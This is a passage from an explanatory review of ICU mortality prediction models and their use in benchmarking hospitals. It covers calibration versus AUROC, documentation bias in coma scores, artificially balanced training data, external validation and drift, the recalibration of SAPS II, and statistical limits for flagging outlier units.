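For benchmarking, it matters more that the ratio of observed to expected deaths stays near 1 in different kinds of unit. Between 2014 and 2019, the new model's ratio for hospital mortality was 0.98 in mixed medical-surgical ICUs but 1.15 in neurological ICUs, so a typical neurological unit would appear to have 15% more deaths than expected. The ratios with APACHE IVb, the later version, were much closer, at 0.91 and 0.94, even though its AUROC was lower in both kinds of unit. A customer comparing a neurological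 ICU with a general one could therefore be worse off with the new model.

### Documentation bias in the coma score

One of the developers' main aims was to reduce documentation bias, which is error caused by how staff record data. They were most concerned about the Glasgow Coma Scale, a strong predictor of death that rates a patient's eye opening, speech and movement. The total runs from 3 for a completely unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully alert one.

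Staff can't properly score a heavily sedated patient on the Glasgow Coma Scale. They should record that medication prevented scoring, but some enter a 3, as if the patient were in a coma, and others enter a 15. If a hospital habitually enters 3, its patients look sicker than they are, so its expected deaths rise and its SMR falls. The Philips model has a separate category for patients whom staff couldn't score because of medication. It also uses the last score at 24 hours, whereas APACHE uses the worst, so a patient who has woken up after sedation for surgery should no longer count as comatose.

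Philips tested this in two health systems that had changed how they recorded the score, one unintentionally through a software update and the other deliberately.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| **System A:** patients with a score of 3 | 8% | 5% |
| Average risk of death in hospital, APACHE IVa | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| Average risk of death in hospital, Philips model | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| **System B:** patients with a score of 3 | 23.7% | 5.1% |
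| Average risk of death in hospital, APACHE IVa | 19.8% | 15.4% |
| Average risk of death in hospital, Philips model | 11.0% | 10.4% |

Suppose that 110 of every 1,000 patients in System B died in both years. The SMR would rise from 0.56 to 0.71 under APACHE IVa, but only from 1.00 to 1.06 under the Philips model. By APACHE IVa's measure, the hospitals would seem to have become much worse when only their record-keeping had changed. The patients may also have changed a little between the two years, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the mortality predicted by APACHE IVa.

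Van Schaik and colleagues looked for the same problem across many units. Three of the four authors worked for Philips and the fourth for Microsoft. They grouped ICUs by how often staff recorded a score of 3, the lowest score, and counted a false positive whenever a patient with a predicted risk above 5% survived. In the 5% of units that recorded a 3 most often, the false-positive rate was 0.36 with the older model and 0.18 with the GAM.

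Much of that fall probably has little to do with coma scores, because false positives also fell by 40% in the middle group of units and by 36% in those that recorded a score of 3 least often. Under the GAM, survivors in the units that recorded it most were still 1.8 times as likely to be false positives as survivors in the units that recorded it least, compared with 2.3 times under the older model. Some of the remaining gap may be genuine, because units that record more comatose patients may have more of them. In the units that recorded a 3 most often, the GAM also flagged slightly fewer of the patients who died, 89% against 92% for the older model. For benchmarking, the before-and-after comparison in the two health systems is stronger evidence, because it shows the effect on the predicted risks, which add up to expected deaths.

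The same analysis found little difference in AUROC between women (0.922) and other patients (0.925), or between racial groups (0.922 to 0.934). This is somewhat reassuring, but similar AUROCs do not show that the model is equally well calibrated in each group.

### When machine learning adds little

Researchers have compared machine learning with regression for ICU patients since at least 2008, when Verplancke and colleagues tested a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates patients who died from survivors. On 100 test patients, its AUROC was 0.80, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a difference that chance could easily explain. The support vector machine was poorly calibrated even on the patients used to build it, while the regression was well calibrated.

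Later projects used far more data. The Super ICU Learner of Pirracchio and colleagues (2015) combined the predictions of many algorithms, giving more weight to those that did best on patients not used for fitting. *HQML-ICU* reports an AUROC of about 0.88 for the Super ICU Learner. Delahanty and colleagues (2018) developed an automated machine-learning model specifically for risk adjustment in intensive care.

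Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, summarize a 2019 review of studies from across medicine. In 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had, on average, no advantage in AUROC over logistic regression. The review provided little evidence about calibration, because 79% of the studies it covered did not report it. Hu and colleagues argue that regression suits typical clinical data, which are noisy and contain few patients and few inputs. They cite one study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many deaths or other events per input as logistic regression to perform stably.

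Murray, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, expected medication data to improve machine learning's predictions. They used 27 variables from 991 ICU patients in North Carolina, including a score for the complexity of each patient's medication. The three machine-learning models had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.86 for a logistic regression with all 27 variables and 0.81 for the SOFA score alone.

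These results came from a test set of about 200 patients, of whom only about 20 died, too few to detect a modest advantage for either approach. The models then did worse on 12,290 patients in Oregon. The full regression's AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the random forest's was still 0.80. The regression had only about three deaths per variable in its training data, so it had probably fit quirks of the North Carolina patients. The random forest was poorly calibrated, so it would not have produced reliable expected deaths either. The study is stronger evidence against building any model on so few patients than against machine learning.

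The newer methods outperform the older ones when there are more patients. *HQML-ICU* used 38,624 stays from MIMIC-IV and kept the natural mortality rate of 12.8%. The AUROC was 0.77 for SAPS II, 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.85 for a neural network and 0.86 for XGBoost. The paper's own method, which simulates a small quantum computer, reached 0.87. But the logistic regression gave each input a single weight and could not fit curves, so a GAM might have scored closer to the newer methods.

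The choice of inputs matters more than the choice among similar algorithms. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* used only vital signs from the first 24 hours in MIMIC-IV, and its three versions of boosted trees, including XGBoost, had AUROCs between 0.798 and 0.803. XGBoost reached 0.86 in *HQML-ICU*, which also used laboratory results, treatments and diagnoses. The patients were not identical, but the first study's missing inputs are the most likely reason for most of the gap.

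In one study of emergency department patients, LightGBM, a machine learning method, outperformed logistic regression in one test but not in another. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based mortality prediction models for emergency department patients*, compared nine models in 1,389 patients at a Chinese hospital, using measurements from the first 30 minutes. LightGBM did best on the 278 test patients, with an AUROC of 0.961, against 0.949 for logistic regression, but only 32 of those patients died. In fivefold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data once as the test set, both methods had an AUROC of 0.907.

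They had also dropped every patient with any missing value, including arterial blood gas results. Doctors don't usually order that test for minor injuries, and the 11.6% mortality suggests that the remaining patients were much sicker than those in a typical emergency department. The model may not work for the patients who were dropped.

*Use of artificial intelligence in predicting in-hospital cardiac and respiratory arrest* describes a study that used triage data to predict cardiac arrest. Machine learning clearly outperformed NEWS, a simple early warning score, but did not significantly outperform logistic regression. When a paper compares a new algorithm only with an old points system, readers can't tell whether the algorithm or the extra data made the difference.

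### Artificially balanced data

Most ICU patients survive, and some researchers worry that a model trained on so few deaths will predict deaths poorly. They therefore "balance" the data by discarding survivors, duplicating deaths or generating artificial ones. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Establishment of ICU Mortality Risk Prediction Models with Machine Learning Algorithm*, started with 67,748 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 7,055 (10.4%) died. They kept all the patients who died, randomly chose an equal number of survivors, and then split this balanced sample into training and test sets. XGBoost had the AUROC of 0.918 mentioned earlier, and logistic regression had 0.872.

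The high AUROC probably has more to do with the choice of patients than with the balancing. *HQML-ICU* excluded 18,943 people who left the ICU within 24 hours, many of whom must have been easy to recognize as survivors, while Pang and colleagues did not set a minimum stay. *HQML-ICU* attributes the high AUROC to the balancing, but AUROC compares patients who died with survivors in pairs, so discarding survivors at random should not change it much for a given model.

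Balancing distorts almost everything else. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who die and 15% of those who survive. In a balanced test set, 84% of the flagged patients die, but at the true mortality of 10.4%, only 38% do.

The predicted risks are wrong too. Discarding survivors at this rate multiplies every patient's apparent odds of death by 60,693 / 7,055, or about 8.6, so a true risk of 5% appears to be 31%. In an ICU with 900 patients at 5% risk and 100 at 60%, 105 would die on average. A model that was well calibrated on the balanced data would predict about 373 deaths, giving an SMR of 0.28, so an ordinary unit would appear to prevent nearly three quarters of expected deaths.

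This also undermines Pang and colleagues' recommendation of XGBoost for patients whose outcome is most uncertain. They recommend it because it was the best calibrated of their models for predicted risks between 40% and 70%. In the original population, those predictions correspond to true risks of roughly 7% to 21%, and most doctors would expect patients at that risk to live.

An analyst can undo this kind of balancing by dividing the predicted odds by 8.6, but it is simpler not to balance at all. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested three common techniques with logistic regression, in simulations and in data on ovarian cancer. None improved the AUROC, and all made the models strongly overestimate risk. Researchers could catch more of the rare outcomes with a similar result by lowering the threshold for flagging a patient. The evidence for other algorithms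 is more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on cardiac surgery, cites work in which balancing raised some algorithms' apparent AUROC but often made them predict too many events.

Some of those gains may not be real. If researchers duplicate deaths before splitting the data, copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model will seem to predict deaths that were already in its training data.

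### What to ask about a reported AUROC

The number of deaths in the test set is the first thing to look for. With 20 deaths among 200 patients, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.96, which includes the AUROCs of nearly every model described here. With 2,000 deaths among 20,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 0.84 to 0.86. If a paper tried nine algorithms on a small test set and reports the best one, some of that algorithm's lead is probably luck.

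A model's AUROC also depends on which survivors are included. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 among seriously ill patients. If researchers double the number of survivors by adding patients who were only in the ICU for observation, and the model gives all of them a lower risk than every patient who died, the AUROC rises to 0.90 without any improvement in the model. In the analysis of the Philips data by van Schaik and colleagues, the same model had an AUROC of 0.96 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that usually responds well to insulin, and 0.82 for cardiac arrest. AUROCs from different groups of patients are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models. A fair comparison tests the models on the same patients, with the same inputs available at the same time, and includes a regression fitted to the same data.

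Finally, a reader who wants to compare hospitals should ask for the predicted and actual number of deaths in a sample whose death rate the researchers have not altered, because a model with a high AUROC can still predict too many deaths. Jiang and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.949, but it classed 60 of the 278 test patients as deaths when only 32 died. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.101, only slightly better than the 0.102 from giving every patient the same 11.5% risk.

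## Testing the model in other hospitals and later years

Regulators apply mortality models to hospitals and years outside the data used to build the models. External validation tests a model on such hospitals or years to find out whether its predictions still hold. For comparing hospitals, the most important result is calibration, because AUROC does not measure whether the model predicts the right total number of deaths.

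### An error that AUROC does not detect

A model can overstate every patient's risk of death by a quarter, so that 4% becomes 5% and 40% becomes 50%, without any change in its AUROC. If 80 of a hospital's patients would be expected to die under average care, this model predicts 100 deaths. When 80 patients die, the SMR is 0.80, and an average hospital appears to have prevented a fifth of its expected deaths. When 96 die, a fifth more than under average care, the SMR is still below 1, at 0.96, so poor results can go unnoticed.

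An error of the same proportion everywhere does limited damage, because analysts can compare each hospital with the national average of 0.80 instead of with 1. Errors that vary with the type of patient are worse, since hospitals treat different types. Statisticians look for both by fitting a line to the results of a validation:

actual log odds of death = a + b × predicted log odds of death

Calibration-in-the-large is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. It is zero if the model predicts the right total number of deaths, negative if it predicts too many and positive if it predicts too few. The calibration slope is the value of b when the analyst lets it vary, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions exaggerate the gap between low-risk and high-risk patients. This often happens when a model has fitted quirks of its training data.

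A model can predict the right total number of deaths and still have a poor calibration slope. Suppose 5,000 patients have a true risk of 5% and the model predicts 3%, while another 1,000 have a true risk of 40% and the model predicts 50%. The model predicts 650 deaths and 650 patients die, so calibration-in-the-large is zero, but the slope is 0.73. A hospital that gave average care would have an SMR of 1.67 if it treated only the low-risk patients and 0.80 if it treated only the high-risk patients.

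A calibration plot shows this by plotting the predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the actual death rate on the vertical axis, either for groups of patients or as a smooth curve. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean fewer patients died than the model predicted. In the example, the low-risk group lies above the diagonal (3% predicted, 5% actual) and the high-risk group below it (50% predicted, 40% actual). Most ICU patients have a low risk, so the right-hand end of the curve may depend on very few people. Hospital comparisons also need separate plots for groups such as neurological or planned surgical patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall plot.

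Older papers often report the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares predicted with actual deaths in each. The result depends heavily on the number of patients, so a badly calibrated model can pass in a small sample and a model with only trivial errors can fail in a very large one. For this reason, Moser, Reinikainen and colleagues (2022) used a version modified for large samples in *Mortality prediction in intensive care units including premorbid functional status*.

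### Moving a model to other hospitals

Most published models have not been externally validated, so readers cannot tell how well they would perform elsewhere. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 systematic review, found 329 studies that used AI to predict short-term mortality in intensive care, of which 41 (12.5%) included external validation. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) found it in 17 of 84 studies. The share depends on which studies reviewers include, and *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* (2024) cites a review in which only about half of the ICU mortality models lacked external validation.

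Even studies with external validation have mostly used similar data. Of the 84 such studies in the 2025 review, which covered other outcomes as well as death, 77 used at least one US dataset and 67 used MIMIC. Some authors also use the word "external" loosely. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* (Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues, 2005) used it for a randomly chosen half of the study's own patients, who came from the same French units and the same two years as the other half.

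Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used data from 50,106 intensive care stays at 46 US hospitals. They divided the data so that no hospital was in both halves, fitted a logistic regression with 82 inputs to one half, and tested it separately on each hospital in the other. Cross-validation in the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854 and an SMR of 0.998. In the new hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and the SMR from 0.56 to 1.43. They report similar results for gradient boosting.

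Chance explains some of that range. At a hospital with 500 patients and a true mortality of 10%, chance would usually put the SMR anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3. The rest is harder to interpret, because the SMR alone doesn't show whether the model underestimates risk at a hospital or the hospital provides poor care. Someone validating a model would read an SMR of 1.43 as a sign of underestimated risk, while a regulator would read it as a sign of poor care.

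A model can perform well on average even when its performance varies between units. Moser and colleagues fitted a model to 61,224 patients in Finland, Estonia and Switzerland, and tested it by leaving out one unit at a time and predicting that unit's deaths from the others' data. The overall calibration slope was 1.01, but chance did not explain 53% to 85% of the variation in performance between units, depending on the measure.

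More flexible models may lose more performance when tested at another hospital. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), models trained at one US hospital and tested on MIMIC-IV lost between 0.06 and 0.12 of AUROC. Logistic regression lost the least and a neural network the most. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) describes a network trained on MIMIC that had an AUROC of 0.942 on other MIMIC patients, 0.868 in the HiRID database from Switzerland and 0.834 in the US eICU database. In an Amsterdam database its AUROC was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. This drop probably has more to do with differences in how the two databases store measurements than with differences in how patients die. Retraining on Amsterdam data raised the AUROC to 0.974, but a network trained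 only on Amsterdam data reached 0.963, so training on MIMIC first had added little.

### Moving a model between countries

Moving a model to another country often harms its calibration more than its AUROC. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* (Tracy, Fazla and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple seven-input score on 447,350 admissions in seven national or regional registries. The equation that turned the score into a probability came from data on Brazilian patients.

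| Registry | AUROC | Observed ÷ expected deaths | Planned surgery | On vasopressors or similar drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.79 | 0.42 | 38% | 38% |
| Netherlands | 0.76 | 0.49 | 35% | 49% |
| Finland | 0.78 | 0.50 | 26% | 61% |
| Brazil | 0.80 | 0.83 | 18% | 14% |
| Nepal | 0.75 | 0.91 | 15% | 11% |
| Uruguay | 0.79 | 1.12 | 20% | 22% |
| India | 0.66 | 1.13 | 15% | 20% |

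The score ranked patients as well in Uruguay as in Australia and New Zealand. But a unit with typical results would have a standardized mortality ratio (SMR, observed deaths divided by predicted deaths) of 0.42 in the Australian and New Zealand registry and 1.12 in the Uruguayan registry.

The last two columns suggest why. The three registries with the lowest ratios had the most planned-surgery patients, most of whom survive, and nobody had validated the score for this group. Their units also used vasopressors the most. Vasopressor use adds points to the score, so doctors who prescribe these drugs readily raise their own unit's expected deaths. These registries are also in rich countries, where care may be better, and seven registries are too few to separate the explanations. Tracy and colleagues recommend the score for describing how ill patients are in international research, but not as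 a replacement for locally calibrated models when judging individual units.

Their results also show that summary figures can easily mislead. In India, 13% more patients died than the model predicted, even though the calibration intercept of −0.58 suggests overprediction. The intercept came from a line whose slope was free to vary, and India's slope was only 0.55. Such an intercept describes patients with a predicted risk of 50%, where the log odds are zero, and most patients are far below that. Australia and New Zealand had the worst overprediction but the best Brier score of the seven, 0.087, because only 8.1% of patients died. Giving every patient there a risk of 8.1% would have produced a better score, 0.074.

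In *Mortality Prediction Performance Under Geographical, Temporal, and COVID-19 Pandemic Dataset Shift* (2025), Tohyama, McCoy and colleagues compared several models on the same patients, using the Japanese intensive care database from 2015 to 2022. One was GOSSIS-1, a newer score that they describe as using machine learning approaches. According to *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning* (2025), its developers used logistic regression to build it from more than 200,000 admissions in the US and more than 60,000 in Australia and New Zealand.

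| Model | AUROC | SMR in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| APACHE III | 0.908 | 0.46 |
| GOSSIS-1 | 0.908 | 0.89 |
| Japan Risk of Death, calibrated locally | 0.910 | 0.97 |

APACHE II gave an SMR of 0.39. AUROC gave no reason to prefer any one of the models in the table, but with APACHE III, Japanese units would appear to have fewer than half the expected number of deaths.

Tohyama and colleagues treat the SMR nearest to 1 as a sign of the best calibration. That is reasonable for a model meant to compare Japanese units with each other, but it assumes that Japanese care is no better than care in the countries that supplied the data. If better care led to 11% fewer deaths in Japan, an SMR of 0.89 would be correct. They also found that GOSSIS-1 was poorly calibrated for trauma and neurological conditions, which matters more for benchmarking within Japan. The Philips model had a similar problem in neurological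 units.

### Drift

Even in the same hospital, a model can fail over time as patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which is called drift. For example, SAPS II, published in 1993, overpredicted deaths in later data. Its ratio of observed to predicted deaths (SMR) was 0.84 in Le Gall and colleagues' data from 1998 and 1999. *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores* (2017) reports an SMR of 0.75 for SAPS II and 0.91 for the newer SAPS 3, among 5,266 patients at 120 centers in 17 European countries.

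Part of the error came from individual items whose link with death had changed. One was AIDS, which was far more deadly when the developers of SAPS II set its points than after effective drug combinations arrived later in the 1990s. Adjusting the total can't fully correct an outdated item like this, because the model will still predict too many deaths in units that treat many patients with AIDS.

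Drift can also be sudden. GOSSIS-1's performance in Japan was stable from 2015 to 2019, then worsened across many diseases in 2020, more than APACHE III's did. Tohyama and colleagues suggest that complex models are more sensitive to stress on a health system, but a comparison of two scores can't establish that. It's also unclear how much of the change was model error, because if overstretched units gave worse care in 2020, observed deaths should have exceeded expected deaths.

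Changes in record-keeping can affect a model's measured performance. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite work on MIMIC-III in which the AUROC of mortality models fell suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Changes in how staff record coma scores can also shift the number of expected deaths, and if a model's predictions influence treatment, they can turn out wrong as a result.

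A test on patients from another period may not isolate the effect of time. Murray and colleagues' models all did worse on 4,878 patients from a separate period in North Carolina than in the original test. But 19.8% of these patients died, about twice the rate in the original test set, so they were probably sicker.

### The French attempts to repair SAPS II

France collects SAPS II nationally, and researchers there have tried to keep it usable for benchmarking. Le Gall and colleagues found that 43 of 97 units had SMRs significantly below 1 under the original equation. They then recalibrated the model by keeping each patient's score but fitting a new equation to convert scores into probabilities of death. This brought the overall SMR to 1.01 and reduced the number of units with SMRs significantly below 1 to 11.

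The recalibrated model still mispredicted deaths for some groups of patients. Those admitted for a drug overdose died at only a quarter of the predicted rate, and they made up between 0 and 40% of a unit's admissions. If overdoses accounted for 20 of a unit's 100 expected deaths and its other results were average, only 85 patients would die and the SMR would be 0.85, whatever the quality of care. Adding overdose and five other simple inputs, including where patients came from and how long they had already been in hospital, corrected the error. Seven units had SMRs significantly different from 1 only under the recalibrated model, and three only under the expanded one.

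Kamel and colleagues (2026, *Critical Care*) did a much larger update using the French national database of hospital stays. They built two models on 2,156,332 adult ICU stays from 2015 to 2023, validated them on 242,465 stays from 2024, and checked them again on 97,937 from 2025. One model was a recalibrated SAPS II. The other, called augmented SAPS II, added demographic characteristics and comorbidities (other illnesses, such as cancer or liver disease). The researchers identified comorbidities from diagnosis codes and grouped them using the Elixhauser classification, a standard list.

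The original SAPS II greatly overpredicted deaths. Its calibration-in-the-large was −1.10 and its slope was 0.72, so a predicted risk of 50% meant an actual risk of roughly 25%. In the derivation data, both new models had a calibration-in-the-large of about 0 and a slope of about 1. In the 2024 data, their SMRs stayed near 1, and the AUROC was 0.862 for the augmented model, compared with 0.835 for SAPS II. These results are strong for the French average, but a test on the next year's patients in the same country is weak evidence of how the model would perform abroad or in ten years.

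Kamel and colleagues also measured how much hospitals still differed after risk adjustment. They used a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which models each hospital's deaths as its expected deaths multiplied by a hospital effect and estimates the variance of those effects after allowing for chance. Recalibration did not change this variance, but the augmented model reduced it by 28.7%.

For example, suppose hospitals A and B each have 200 expected deaths under the original SAPS II score, but A's patients have more cancer and liver disease, a difference the score largely misses.

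| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 150 | 120 |
| SMR, original model (200 and 200 expected) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| SMR, recalibrated model (135 and 135 expected) | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| SMR, model with comorbidities (145 and 125 expected) | 1.03 | 0.96 |

Recalibration lowers the expected deaths at both hospitals, so A's SMR remains 25% higher than B's. It uses one equation for the whole country, so two patients with the same score still get the same risk, however different their other illnesses. Adjusting for those differences requires information about the patients that the score leaves out.

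The 28.7% fall is in variance, which is expressed in squared units, so the typical size of a hospital effect, measured by its standard deviation, fell by only about 16%. Most of the difference between French hospitals remains unexplained.

The fall could also be interpreted in two ways. If comorbidities existed before admission and hospitals record them equally well, the augmented model makes a fairer comparison. But the Elixhauser list includes clotting disorders and disturbances of salt and fluid balance, which can develop during a hospital stay. If a hospital's coders enter complications of poor care as comorbidities, the SMR will not show a real difference in quality. Thorough coding can also hide such a difference. Le Gall and colleagues noted that an audit of the French database had found too few comorbidities recorded, and their model did not use them except for overdose, which they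 counted as a reason for admission.

*Critical care outcome prediction equation model, version 7* (Duke, Hirth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Australian state of Victoria that guards against part of this problem. It also relies on diagnosis codes, but uses a flag to exclude conditions that began after admission, and it leaves out ventilation and vasopressors. Across 47 hospitals, adjusting for patients reduced the share of the variation in 90-day mortality that lay between units from 0.11 to 0.04. The exclusions make it more plausible that this reduction reflects better adjustment, although that still depends on coders setting the flag correctly.

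### Recalibrate, refit or replace

Recalibration is the easiest way to repair a model that fails a test. Analysts estimate a and b from recent patients and use them to adjust the model's predictions. This leaves the AUROC unchanged if all patients get the same correction. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) recalibrated APACHE IV for the Dutch intensive care registry. They let the level and slope differ in each calendar year from 2013 to 2023, and treated coronary bypass patients separately.

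For benchmarking, the recalibration has to use the whole group of hospitals. Johnson and colleagues instead adjusted their shared model to the largest of their test hospitals. This worked well for prediction. The shared model had an AUROC of 0.849 there, while a model built only from that hospital's patients had an AUROC of 0.614 with 200 patients and 0.796 with 2,400. A doctor at the bedside would want the locally adjusted version, but a regulator should not use it, because adjusting the model to one hospital pushes that hospital's SMR to about 1 even if its care is poor.

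Refitting keeps the inputs but re-estimates every weight, so it can correct the weight of an item such as AIDS whose meaning has changed. It needs more data than recalibration, including the separate items behind each score. Le Gall and colleagues could not refit SAPS II because those items were not routinely available.

Replacing the model allows new inputs or a different method, and is the only remedy when the old inputs miss important differences between patients. It is also the most disruptive option. Aegerter, Boumendil and colleagues, in *SAPS II revisited*, updated the score for 32 units in the Paris area and found that the units' rank order changed. A hospital's rank can therefore change in the year of the switch even if its patients and care stay the same.

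Updating the model also changes what a trend in the SMR means. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths against 100 expected, and five years later has 90 deaths among the same number of equally ill patients. The original model still predicts 100 deaths, so the SMR falls from 1.00 to 0.90. If mortality for such patients has meanwhile fallen by 20% nationally, a recalibrated model predicts 80 deaths and gives an SMR of 1.13. The hospital has improved, but by less than the national average. Annual recalibration, as in the Dutch analysis, compares hospitals with each other but resets the national average SMR to 1 every year, so it can't show whether the country's results are improving.

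Registries can keep both comparisons by running an unchanged model alongside the updated one, though drift will gradually make the unchanged model harder to interpret. After refitting or replacing a model, they should recalculate earlier years with the new one before drawing a trend, which is possible only if the old records contain the inputs it needs. Le Gall and colleagues considered SAPS 3 more sophisticated than their expanded SAPS II, but cited as an advantage of the expanded score that hospitals could calculate it from data they already had.

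## Calculating a hospital's mortality ratio and deciding whether it is unusual

Suppose a regulator applies a mortality model to an intensive care unit that admitted 800 patients in a year. The model predicts 96 deaths, but 115 patients died, so the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) is 115 / 96 = 1.20. Before acting on the 19 extra deaths, the regulator needs to know how likely it is that chance alone would produce an excess this large, and whether another reasonable model would have led to the same conclusion.

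### An interval for one unit

Byar's method is a common way to calculate an approximate 95% interval for an SMR. With O observed and E expected deaths, the limits are:

lower limit = (O / E) × (1 − 1/(9O) − 1.96/(3√O))³

upper limit = ((O + 1) / E) × (1 − 1/(9(O + 1)) + 1.96/(3√(O + 1)))³

For 115 observed deaths, the formulas give 94.9 and 138.0. Dividing these by E, which is 96, gives an interval of 0.99 to 1.44. The interval only just includes 1, so chance is still a plausible explanation.

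If a second model predicts 88 deaths for the same patients, the SMR rises to 1.31 and the interval becomes 1.08 to 1.57. A regulator who flags every unit whose interval lies entirely above 1 would flag this unit using the second model but not the first. Yet the models' average predicted risks are 12% and 11%, a small difference for this field. The interval doesn't reflect this difference because it allows for chance in the observed deaths but is calculated as if the expected deaths were exact.

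Even the formula used to estimate chance variation can change whether a hospital's death count is considered unusual. Byar's method assumes that deaths follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation for 96 expected deaths is √96, or 9.8. If all 800 patients had a risk of exactly 12%, the true standard deviation would be √(800 × 0.12 × 0.88), or 9.2. The 19 extra deaths are 1.94 standard deviations by the first calculation and 2.07 by the second, so only the second exceeds the usual cutoff of 1.96.

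Some reports instead publish a risk-standardized mortality rate. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007) describes this rate as the SMR multiplied by the overall death rate of the state or region. If 10% of all patients there die, an SMR of 1.20 becomes a rate of 12%. The rate is easier to read than the SMR but just as uncertain.

### Funnel plots and multiple comparisons

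A regulator usually has many units to check. A funnel plot shows them all on one chart, with expected deaths on the horizontal axis and the SMR on the vertical axis. Control limits on either side of 1 show how far chance alone would usually move a unit of each size. They are roughly 1 ± 1.96/√E for 95% limits and 1 ± 3.09/√E for 99.8% limits, so they narrow as expected deaths increase:

| Expected deaths | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
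|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| 88 | 0.79 to 1.21 | 0.67 to 1.33 |
| 96 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.15 |

The invented unit is just inside the 95% limits under the first model and between the 95% and 99.8% limits under the second.

The wider limits account for multiple comparisons. About one ordinary unit in 40 will exceed the upper 95% limit by chance each year, so a regulator monitoring 100 ordinary units would wrongly flag two or three. Over ten years, each unit would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. With 99.8% limits, that chance falls to about 1%.

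With the 99.8% limit, regulators miss more units whose mortality is truly high. If a unit with 96 expected deaths has a true SMR of 1.2, it will exceed the 95% limit in about half of all years, but the 99.8% limit in only about 15%. Termorshuizen and colleagues explain that registries often accept this because publicly labelling a unit a high outlier can damage its reputation and its staff's careers.

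### Overdispersion

SMRs often vary more than chance would predict, which statisticians call overdispersion. Hospitals may differ in the quality of their care, in illnesses that the model leaves out, and in how staff record data. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, a study of Japanese intensive care units, measures overdispersion with a factor φ. For Poisson limits, φ is the average of (O − E)²/E across the units, which should be about 1 if chance alone explains the variation.

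Analysts can multiply the variance by φ, which widens the limits by a factor of √φ. If φ is 2.5, the upper 95% limit for a unit with 88 expected deaths rises from 1.21 to 1.33. The invented unit's SMR of 1.31 is then inside the limits, even under the second model.

This adjustment is fair if the extra variation comes from things hospitals can't control. If it comes from poor care, widening the limits hides that from the regulator, and the limits become wider as more hospitals provide poor care. The Dutch intensive care registry reduces this problem by limiting the influence of the most extreme units when it estimates φ.

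A single factor for all hospitals also ignores their size. Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, show why standard tests flag too many large providers. If providers' true results differ slightly for reasons outside their control, chance variation obscures the differences when there are few patients, but a test will detect even a trivial difference when there are enough. In one example, the standard deviation is 1 between providers and 5 between patients. By their formula, a test designed to flag 5% of providers as worse than average would flag 12% of those with 25 patients, 23% of those with 100 and 34% of those with 400. To correct this, they estimate the normal spread separately for providers of different sizes, using mainly the results near the middle so that a few very poor providers don't widen the limits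 for everyone.

These choices greatly affect how many results are flagged as unusual in the Dutch registry. Termorshuizen and colleagues analyzed 877 annual results from 88 units. They found 98 results above the upper 95% limit, whereas chance alone would produce about 22. Only four were above the 99.8% limit after the registry widened it for overdispersion.

Mortality differed even among units inside the limits. Termorshuizen and colleagues compared patients with the same predicted risk in pairs of randomly chosen units. Among the 671 results inside the 95% limits, the odds of death in the worse unit were typically 1.13 times those in the better one, so a patient with a 10% risk of death in the better unit would have a risk of about 11% in the worse one. Some units stayed near the upper edge for years without crossing the widest limits.

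Combining years can reveal a persistent excess of deaths that no single year shows. A unit with 96 expected deaths a year and an SMR of 1.15 is inside the 95% limits every year. After five years it has 552 deaths against 480 expected, and the upper limits have narrowed to 1.09 (95%) and 1.14 (99.8%), so the same SMR of 1.15 is outside both. The drawback is that this warning takes five years to appear.

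### Small hospitals and shrinkage

Rankings are least reliable for small units. A unit with 10 expected deaths has an SMR of 0.8 if eight patients die and 1.2 if 12 do, so four deaths could move it from near the top of a league table to near the bottom. It would take 160 more deaths to move a unit with 400 expected deaths as far. Small units therefore tend to fill both ends of a ranking and to change places from year to year. *Hospital Mortality*, a paper on health systems in low- and middle-income countries, recommends funnel plots partly because they discourage this kind of ranking.

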